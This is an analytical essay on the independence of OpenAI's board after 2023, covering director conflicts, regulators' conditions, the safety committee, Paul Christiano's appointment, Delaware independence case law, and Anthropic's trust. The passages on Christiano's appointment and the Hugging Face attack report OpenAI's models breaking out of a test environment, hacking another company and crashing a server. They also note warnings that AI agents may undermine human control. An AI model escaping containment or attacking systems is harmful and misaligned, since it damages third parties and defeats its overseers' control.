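The appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026 gave the critics their best evidence of a commercial turn. Vélez's digital bank, Nubank, has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his posts included chief risk officer and treasurer, before he joined BNY. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation praised their "disciplined governance" and their philanthropy, and Taylor said their experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people. The announcement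 did not mention a stock market listing, although according to Dina, OpenAI was considering one for as soon as 2027.

A company preparing to sell shares needs directors who understand audits, regulators and risk, and a charity whose wealth is mostly those shares might also want the listing to go well. But both men sit on the nonprofit's board as well as the business's. The nonprofit's directors may one day have to tell the business to give up revenue, perhaps by delaying a model, and that decision would lower the share price they were recruited to help support.

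By late 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the business's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions were Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, whose appointment that September met a condition set by California's regulators. Dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two thirds of the business's non-employee directors. If those nine are the whole board of the business, eight of them are not employees, so removing Altman takes six votes and any three can block it. The Foundation's board could still replace those three. The same rule would have been easy to satisfy on the board that fired him in 2023, because only three directors were not employees and two votes would have been enough.

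### Directors' business with OpenAI

The conflicts that *OpenAI Report Card* documents involve three of the eleven directors.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI | Reply or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies, including roughly $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy | The companies have done business with OpenAI; Helion has been in talks to sell it power | Denies wrongdoing and says he avoids conflicts under corporate rules |
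| Taylor | Co-founder and chief executive of Sierra, which builds AI customer-service agents | Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" | Sees no inherent conflict; has promised to recuse himself where interests overlap |
| D'Angelo | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and Brockman also have stakes | OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the October 2025 agreement | None known |

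#### Altman

The list of Altman's holdings came out in court on May 12, 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He has denied wrongdoing, Outlook Business reports. Six Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into allegations that he had pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the number of attorneys general at ten.

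A chief executive's conflicts of interest are evidence about the board only if the directors knew of them and let them pass, and there is little evidence on whether they did. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that it understood the new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, but that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The new directors therefore seem to have taken the problem more seriously than critics usually acknowledge. However, outsiders cannot judge how well the audit committee works without knowing which deals it examined and whether it stopped any.

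#### Taylor

Sierra, Taylor's company, involves less money but is a more direct problem for the board's independence. Fortune (2024) reports that it launched in February 2024, within three months of Taylor becoming chair, with $110 million from the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark. The article contrasts him with Reid Hoffman, who had given up his board seat over such conflicts of interest.

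Recusal deals with board votes on contracts with Sierra, but it does much less about the chair's everyday position, because OpenAI's managers can help or hurt a partner through prices, early access to models and decisions about which products to launch themselves. Few of those choices come to a board vote. Taylor may never have thought about this when judging Altman. Even so, a rule meant to keep supervisors independent would normally prohibit such a relationship unless the sums were trivial for both companies.

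#### D'Angelo

D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman all stood to gain from the very large Cerebras contract if OpenAI's money made Cerebras more valuable. How serious this is depends on the size of D'Angelo's stake and whether he left the room when the board discussed the contract. But he is a poor example of an Altman ally on the board, because he voted to fire Altman.

#### The restructuring

The board's largest transaction was the restructuring, which removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return. He charged $1,500 an hour and relied partly on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of the mission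 it could not afford, Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

He made the same criticism of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were directors, which makes it harder to use against the later board. If the nonprofit made a poor bargain both times, the more likely explanation is that any board in its position negotiates badly with an investor it depends on.

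### Safety experience after 2023

Campbell joined OpenAI because of its mission and was working there when the board fired Altman. In 2024 she was on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. She testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, and she left.

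Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she had lost her team, but her description of the board is easy to check. The seven directors in March 2024 were four current or former technology chief executives, an economist, a lawyer and the former head of the Gates Foundation. None had made a career in AI safety or AI policy. Among the directors who had voted to remove Altman, Toner had worked on AI policy for years, and Sutskever was then leading OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems.

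None of the board candidates Microsoft suggested had a background in safety either. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

The gap narrowed when Kolter joined in 2024 and Christiano in 2026. But these two researchers are the only directors who do not also sit on the business's board, which makes the company's commercial decisions, so the people best able to judge a technical warning have no vote there.

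*OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years and dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. These facts fit the charge, but management usually decides how to organise research teams, and it isn't known whether the directors approved those decisions, objected or learned of them afterwards. Campbell's point doesn't establish capture either. A board can lack safety expertise because its members want to please Altman, or because nobody in the negotiations thought to ask for it.

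### Loyalty to Altman, a commercial outlook or seniority

The critics tend to conflate three things that the later directors might have in common. The directors might be personally loyal to Altman, they might believe that OpenAI should grow quickly and reward its investors, or they might just be the sort of eminent executives that large organisations usually appoint to their boards.

Of the grounds for the charge, directors' personal loyalty to Altman has the weakest support. Altman helped choose the first three directors and regained his own seat, and Simo went to work for him. But D'Angelo had voted against him, Altman accepted Summers only grudgingly, and Christiano has warned publicly about losing control over AI. *OpenAI Report Card* bases its case on money and overlapping board seats and contains little about friendship.

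There is more evidence that the directors share a commercial outlook. That would explain the bankers, the terms of the restructuring and the board's tolerance of Taylor's position at Sierra. It would differ from control by management's allies, because directors who cared mainly about the company's value would dismiss Altman if he became a liability. It would amount to capture only if they put investors' returns ahead of the mission, which is as hard to prove as the matching charge against the effective altruists.

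The board is best described by its members' seniority in business. In December 2026, six of its eleven members were current or former chief executives, and two more had been the chair or president of a large business. Just before the 2023 firing, only Altman and D'Angelo were running companies. The text thread also supports this description. Smith recommended one candidate as "solid, thoughtful, calm" and another as "firm, practical", and GeekWire's account includes no discussion of what any candidate believed about AI.

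A long business career may predict someone's opinion about AI risk, because people who have spent decades expanding companies are probably more inclined than most to see delay as harmful. They also tend to know each other. Ogunlesi, Vince and Vélez have all worked for Goldman Sachs or served on its board, and Vélez was once a partner at Sequoia, which later funded Taylor's company. Loeber treated comparable links between Toner and McCauley as a sign that they would vote together. That inference is as strong or as weak for the three people with Goldman Sachs ties as it is for Toner and McCauley.

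Loyalty to Altman and a commercial outlook predict the same votes as long as his interests match the company's. They predict different votes when he would gain from a deal that is bad for OpenAI, such as a power contract on terms generous to Helion.

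## The reply that the later board is independent, and how to tell

In June 2026, OpenAI described every director of its Foundation except Altman as independent, and none of the three people it has added since works for the company. Defenders of the board say its members are too well established to need Altman's favour. They can also point to the safety committee, which has delayed releases. Critics accept most of these facts but doubt that the directors should be called independent.

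### The case for the board

GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that the old board's handling of the firing was "amateur city" and that nobody ever gave him a specific explanation for it. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI. He said the board was free to ignore the names Microsoft suggested.

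For the most part it did, since only Desmond-Hellmann later joined. This is a good answer to the claim that Microsoft picked the directors, but a weaker one to the claim that Microsoft ruled people out.

A serious argument supports Nadella's wish for directors with more "maturity". The 2023 directors had a valid majority and reasonable grounds for distrusting Altman, yet they lost within five days, partly because they hadn't prepared the staff or the investors. A board that can't uphold its decisions isn't independent in any useful sense. People who have run large organisations would probably manage a dismissal better, though they may be less inclined to attempt one.

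The chair's defence, made in October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone*, is that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor, 2025). OpenAI says it puts nearly the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance". That is a sensible reason, since directors who attend the business's meetings depend less on management for information. The 2023 board constantly complained about that dependence.

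At trial, however, Taylor described the nonprofit more narrowly. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he said that the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates that monitors the restructuring, objected that this description ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the business. Taylor was answering a question about research, which the business does conduct. Still, a chair who thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a grantmaker may be slow to use its power to stop a release.

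### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states dropped their objections that October in return for commitments from OpenAI.

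#### The definition of an independent director

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the business's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". That wording is broad enough to cover a close friendship or a shared investment. But the memorandum leaves the decision about who qualifies to "the determination of the PBC Board", so the directors judge each other's independence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that the directors might read the standard too narrowly.

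The business has nine directors, so at least five must be independent. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine. Besides Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, these are Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund, and Vélez and Vince, whose banks are OpenAI customers. If every such tie disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, two short of a majority. OpenAI therefore complies only if at least two of the five non-employees with listed ties still qualify as independent.

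Some of the later directors are probably independent. A bank as large as BNY doesn't depend on OpenAI as a software supplier, and its chief executive has no obvious reason to be lenient with Altman because of the contract. But OpenAI has not published its standard for independence, so outsiders can't tell how carefully the board considered Taylor's position at Sierra, his AI company.

#### Limits on overlap between the boards

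Two directors of the Foundation must stay off the business's board, and one of them must be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Delaware and California worded the rule for the second director differently. Delaware's summary says that within a year the Foundation will have at least two directors who do not serve on the business's board. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board.

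Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. California's wording refers to a "current" director, and if that means one already in office in October 2025, no such director has moved to serving only on the Foundation board. OpenAI itself wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which sounds more like moving an existing director than adding a new one. But "current" could also mean in office when the deadline arrived, and *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. Moving a sitting director would have reduced the number of people on both boards, which instead rose from seven in June 2026 to nine by the autumn.

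#### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest conditions concern this committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security matters, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, called these powers "silver linings".

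The scope of the powers is unclear. Fortune (2026) notes that the business's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. OpenAI has also published neither the contract that gives the committee its right of approval nor the September 2024 board resolution that lists its authorities.

The committee is more separate from management than it was in August 2024, when Kolter joined and, as OpenAI announced, Altman was still a member. Altman left the next month. But only the committee's chair has to stay off the business's board. KPBS (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a "truly independent body" without "any pull toward profits".

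| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most of the business's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee; the rest depends on the board's own unpublished judgement |
| Only independent directors sit on the business's audit, pay and nominating committees | No public confirmation of who sits on them |
| The safety committee's chair stays off the business's board | Met by Kolter, who attends as an observer |
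| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Met in Delaware's wording; open to argument in California's |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Used for two formal delays, according to Kolter |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties to each | No public confirmation |

The conditions also leave the other shareholders some influence. They can't elect directors of the business, but according to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, so if it voted against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That would be hard to organise, and the Foundation could choose the replacements, but the possibility still gives directors a small reason to keep investors happy.

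### The appointment of Paul Christiano

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Seven weeks later, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was an early trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the Foundation.

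Christiano is hard to describe as management's ally. In a statement, he put the risk of losing control over AI at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A steady 4% a year would be about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expects the yearly risk to rise. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow very quickly while the usual training methods reward agents in ways that might lead them to undermine human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

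The choice of Christiano is better evidence of the board's independence than the creation of his seat. The states' deadline required OpenAI to have a second nonprofit-only director by late October, but OpenAI didn't have to choose someone who had said publicly that most people could die.

#### One vote in eleven

The appointment took little voting power from management. Christiano attends the business's board without a vote, so he has no direct say there in its contracts or in dismissing Altman. On the Foundation's board, his vote decides a matter only if the other ten directors split five to five. If each of them independently had an 80% chance of siding with management, this would happen about 3% of the time. On a committee of five, his vote would be decisive about 15% of the time under the same assumption. Real directors influence each other, so neither figure is a forecast, but they suggest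 that his vote matters more on the committee than on the board. If the committee has five members, he and Kolter could stop a release by persuading one other member.

He can also influence the board without winning a vote. A director can ask for documents, put objections in the minutes and resign in public. Because he has published these estimates, his resignation would embarrass OpenAI, especially before a stock market listing, so the directors have a reason to take his objections seriously. But he can resign only once, and if the Foundation has kept the removal rule in its 2016 bylaws, a majority could dismiss him first.

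#### Reactions

Christiano also posted *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong, where readers disagreed sharply. One had resigned in response from Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers. This reader thought that AI companies had "heavily captured" the safety community, and interpreted Christiano's association with OpenAI as a commitment not to speak honestly about such companies. In 2023, the movement's critics had feared almost the reverse, that safety advocates would take over the company.

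Another reader called the role defensible and trusted Christiano to leave and say why if it went badly. Others asked about the non-disparagement agreement he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never publicly mentioned. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and said that he owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and owns none now. Because he had kept quiet about the agreement, it is fair to wonder how readily he would speak out as a director.

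Outside the safety community, *OpenAI Report Card* said the timing looked like a PR move during an uproar over safety. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, objected instead that because Christiano keeps his government post, the promised recusals would hardly calm fears about the industry's influence over policymakers.

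### What a test of independence measures

#### Money

Under the New York Stock Exchange's money test, a director isn't independent if their employer does too much business with the listed company. The limit is $1 million a year or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. If OpenAI listed there, the limit for a bank with revenue of $20 billion would be $400 million, so Vince would almost certainly pass. For a start-up with revenue of $150 million, the limit would be $3 million. A company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, as Sierra does, could easily spend that much, so Taylor might fail.

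A listing might not force any change, though. The exchange exempts a company from its rule that most directors be independent when one holder controls the election of directors, as the Foundation does at OpenAI. The states' conditions would then still be the main requirement.

Tests like this are easy to apply and fairly objective, but they can't identify a faction held together by belief. Toner and McCauley, whom critics accused of voting for a movement, passed more clearly than anyone else on the 2023 board. D'Angelo, by contrast, ran a company that was both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI, and he voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

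#### Social ties

Delaware law governs both of OpenAI's boards, and Delaware courts have sometimes treated friendship and loyalty as seriously as money. The leading case is In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation, which the Court of Chancery decided in 2003. Shareholders had accused Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, and three other directors of insider trading. Oracle asked a committee of two new directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims.

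Both committee members were professors at Stanford University. One of the accused also taught there, another was an alumnus and donor, and Ellison had given the university money and was considering giving more. The professors had tenure and no financial stake in the outcome. The judge, Leo Strine, still held that the committee had not shown it was independent, because people care about colleagues and institutions as well as money.

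In Beam v. Stewart (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship and a shared social circle were not enough to make a director dependent. Stewart's directors were presumed independent, whereas Oracle's committee had to prove its independence. In Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez (2015), the same court doubted the independence of a director who had been friends with the company's chairman for fifty years and had business ties to him. In Sandys v. Pincus (2016), it doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a plane with the controlling shareholder.

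In March 2025 the state's legislature made such challenges harder. When a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standard, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in any deal the director isn't a party to. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. It does not yet apply to OpenAI, because the company's shares aren't listed. After a listing, it could protect the business's directors by making it harder for an investor to argue that one of them was too close to Altman.

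Courts ask about a director's ties to the person whose conduct or deal is in question, so a director can be independent for one decision and not for another. Toner had no known friendship with Altman that would stop her from judging him, but her links to people around Anthropic deserved scrutiny once the board discussed a merger with it. Christiano could face the same problem. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If that rival were Anthropic, his old ties to its founders would matter a good deal.

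Even a strict test of social ties would miss two strangers who vote together because they belong to the same movement. It would also disqualify many people in a field as small as AI safety, where most experts know each other.

#### Conduct

A director's decisions can reveal a loyalty that doesn't show in their finances or friendships, but a single vote against the chief executive may prove little. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family, although he had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. D'Angelo's vote in 2023 is stronger evidence of independence because it was a vote to dismiss Altman.

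The table shows the results of these tests for the board just before the 2023 firing and the board of December 2026. The money test has a loose version and a strict one.

| Test | 2023, six directors | 2026, eleven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Money: not an employee | Three pass: D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | Ten pass: all but Altman |
| Money: not an employee and no listed business tie | Two pass: McCauley, Toner | Five pass: Christiano, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman |
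| Social ties | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded the company together; McCauley and Toner shared a professional circle with links to Anthropic's founders | Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince share links to Goldman Sachs; Altman's backers had wanted Taylor; Christiano has old ties to Anthropic's founders |
| Conduct | Dismissed Altman, discussed a merger with a rival, then gave way | Delayed two releases and appointed a public critic of the industry's safety; earlier, in 2024, the board planned to end nonprofit control |

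The later board looks far more independent on the loose version of the money test, but only a minority of each board passes the strict version. Neither version measures whether a director belongs to a faction.

### Acts that would count as evidence

The best evidence so far comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But the lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee or that the delays did the company little harm. It would help to know how long the delays lasted and whether a competitor was about to release something.

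Acts that management would strongly oppose are better evidence of a board's independence than acts it would tolerate, because a board that management controls might also do the latter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent board has an 80% chance of formally delaying a release in a given year and a controlled board has a 50% chance. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a delay should be about 62% confident that the board is independent. If the chances of refusing a deal that would enrich Altman are 30% and 5%, an observer who starts at even odds and sees a refusal should be about 86% confident. Seeing no refusal should lower the observer's confidence from 50% to only about 42%, since even independent boards rarely refuse deals and may do so in private.

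Altman has a large stake in Helion, so its proposed power contract with OpenAI is the obvious test of the board's independence. It would be good evidence of independence if the board refused the contract or let advisers whom Altman did not choose set the price. So would minutes showing that Taylor left the room when the board discussed a product that competes with Sierra's. The Foundation could also hire its own safety staff and lawyers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

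The board's December 2024 plan to give up the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is evidence against its independence. A board whose main concern was the mission would have needed a very good reason to propose this, and outside regulators, not the directors, seem to have preserved the nonprofit's control. The directors may have thought that OpenAI could not raise enough money any other way, so the proposal does not prove disloyalty, but it does show that they were willing to give up the power their defenders now rely on.

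The Hugging Face attack may be the clearest test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed testing on July 7, after the agents had crashed an internal server, and the attack followed. All this happened before any release, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, though the committee's wider power to require safety measures might have.

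OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack, but outsiders don't know what the committee had heard beforehand. If management had told the committee about the June warning and the committee let the testing continue, it failed at its main job. If management had told it nothing, the directors have much the same complaint about the company that the 2023 board had about Altman. They could demand direct access to incident reports or discipline whoever withheld them.

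## Whether a mission board should share a worldview

A board that exists to protect a mission may need a shared outlook, though both accusations against OpenAI's board treat one as a fault. Nobody expects a hospice charity to reserve board seats for people who think hospices waste money, and an AI company's mission board could reasonably turn away people who think safety is a distraction.

How much the directors need to agree on is a harder question. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a useful case because its first members were mostly people close to effective altruism, and all but one have since left.

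### The case for agreement

A mission that costs money is always under pressure. Employees own shares, investors want returns and competitors release their products first, while the people a bad decision would hurt are rarely present when it is made. A director who doesn't much believe in the mission will find each concession reasonable, such as a shorter test or an earlier release. After enough concessions, the company may still state its mission but no longer follow it, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

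Anthropic's founders seem to accept this argument. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares were listed that November, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". All seven also share a history at OpenAI, which they left in 2020, as Palazzolo notes.

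A divided board can also deadlock. Management keeps training and releasing models unless somebody stops it, so a tied vote on halting a release usually lets the release go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive could break a tie on the board under the rules in force in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation. A board split evenly between believers and sceptics might therefore be little better at stopping a release than a board of sceptics.

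However, the risk of deadlock is a reason to give believers a majority of the seats, not all of them. On a board of seven, five believers can stop a release even if the two sceptics disagree, and the sceptics will at least make them explain their reasons. OpenAI's deadlock over its empty board seats in 2023 also seems to have been more about trust in Altman than beliefs about AI.

### The case against

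"Benefit humanity" is too vague to determine how a director should vote. It could mean getting free medical advice to a billion people as soon as possible, or holding back the model that gives the advice until researchers understand it better. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which suggests that future generations matter but doesn't specify how much.

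If every director reads the mission the same way, nobody on the board will point out that other readings exist. The directors may then treat an objection to their policy as an objection to the mission. Khosla made roughly this criticism of OpenAI's 2023 directors, though he used the word "religion". It would apply equally to a board of executives who all assumed that whatever makes the company grow must be good for humanity.

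Outsiders may find it hard to correct such a mistake. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue the trustees. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", a form Delaware allows, in which the trustees serve a purpose instead of particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees misread the mission in a way that suits the company and its investors, those who can enforce the trust will have little reason to do so.

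Investors have more protection against overzealous trustees. Under the original design described by Morley and his co-authors, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) covers a paper that considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's and names the investors' power to end the arrangement as the key difference. Investors might use that power to stop a board that interprets the company's mission in an extreme way, but it could also make trustees reluctant to defend an interpretation that is correct but unpopular.

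### Agreeing on the goal and disagreeing about the rest

Separating agreement on a goal from agreement on facts, forecasts and methods resolves much of this dispute. Two directors who both want AI to benefit humanity may still disagree about facts that more testing can often settle, such as whether a particular model can break out of its test environment.

Disagreements about forecasts are harder to settle. Christiano and Khosla both say they want AI to help people, but Christiano puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control over it at about 15% within three years, while Khosla thinks the danger from sentient AI is barely worth discussing.

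Directors who agree about the danger may still disagree about methods. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced AI development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A director could share all the founders' fears and still think a worried company should slow down alone, or shouldn't build such systems at all.

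Directors who share a goal can still disagree about a decision because their forecasts differ, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would lead to 100,000 deaths that the model could have prevented, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. A director who thinks it lowers the chance by one in 1,000 expects it to save a million lives, while a director who thinks it lowers the chance by one in 100,000 expects it to save only 10,000. Although both value every life equally, the first should vote for the delay and the second against it.

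So a mission board should insist that directors share its goal, but allow much more disagreement about other things. But a director who cares about humanity and sees no danger will vote the same way on most releases as one who doesn't care. One way to tell them apart is to ask candidates, before they join, what evidence would make them stop a release. A sceptic who can name a test result could change their mind about the danger, while one who can't name anything may not hold the goal in any way that would affect a vote. Candidates who do see a danger should have to say what evidence would persuade them to let a release go ahead.

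A board trying to choose people who share its goal can also easily end up choosing people who share its forecast. When Anthropic announced its first trustees in 2023, it wrote that its board had looked for people with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". Someone who expected AI progress to level off might fail that test despite caring just as much about humanity.

### The trustees since 2023

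The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new trustees since. Before making a choice, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues don't describe the company having a veto.

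*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. Frazier thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. According to loops, the agreement governing the trust was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders can't check all the rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, makes the same complaint.

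The table lists all nine people who have served. GiveWell, which appears twice, is a charity evaluator close to effective altruism that Karnofsky co-founded.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Known link to effective altruism | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | GiveWell has recommended grants to her charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
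| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella charity for the movement | Later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation | First director of the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, which Open Philanthropy funded | 2023 to December 2023 (possible conflicts with RAND's policy work) |
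| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy | 2023 to April 2024 (took a government post) |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | None known | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment; former California Supreme Court justice | None known | January to August 2026 (became an Anthropic executive) |
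| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | None known | Since October 2026 |

All five original trustees had some link to the movement, though Bahl's and Matheny's were loose. In late October 2026, only Shah remained from that group, and one of the five board seats was empty.

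Between April 2024 and June 2025, the trust had only three members, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all from charities that effective altruists run or admire. They chose Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, which suggests that they didn't simply recruit their own kind. The company may have proposed him, so his selection is weak evidence about the trustees' own preferences. But it is hard to reconcile with a movement using the trust to preserve its power.

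### The directors they chose

The trustees' choices for Anthropic's board look even less like effective altruists.

| Director | Background | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former official in Trump's White House | Since February 2026 |
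| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had appointed him, but loops infers that the trust did because the other seats belonged to someone else. Kreps, an executive, joined the board in the same month that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a director with close ties to the movement, left.

None of the four made a career in AI safety, but KSL reports that Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. A drug company's chief executive knows a lot about testing dangerous products and dealing with regulators, but may not know when to distrust the results of an AI test. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

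Three trustees from the charity world chose senior executives for Anthropic's board. Critics treat the similar executives on OpenAI's later board as a sign of Altman's influence, but anyone filling the board of a very large company may prefer such people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic's management might have influenced the trustees' choices too.

The trust's hold on the board is also weaker than "four of seven" suggests. The seat Kreps left was still empty in late October 2026, so the trust had only three of the six sitting directors. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refuse the trust's choice and refer it to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The company's filing lists its "truth-seeking environment" among its main advantages, The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders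 to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports, and employees who work in that culture might well judge candidates much as the founders do.

### Accusations of ideological bias

The best-known accusations against Anthropic came from the Trump administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei replied in a public statement a week later that Anthropic cared about policy and not politics, and that it agreed with the administration on much of AI policy. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competing models.

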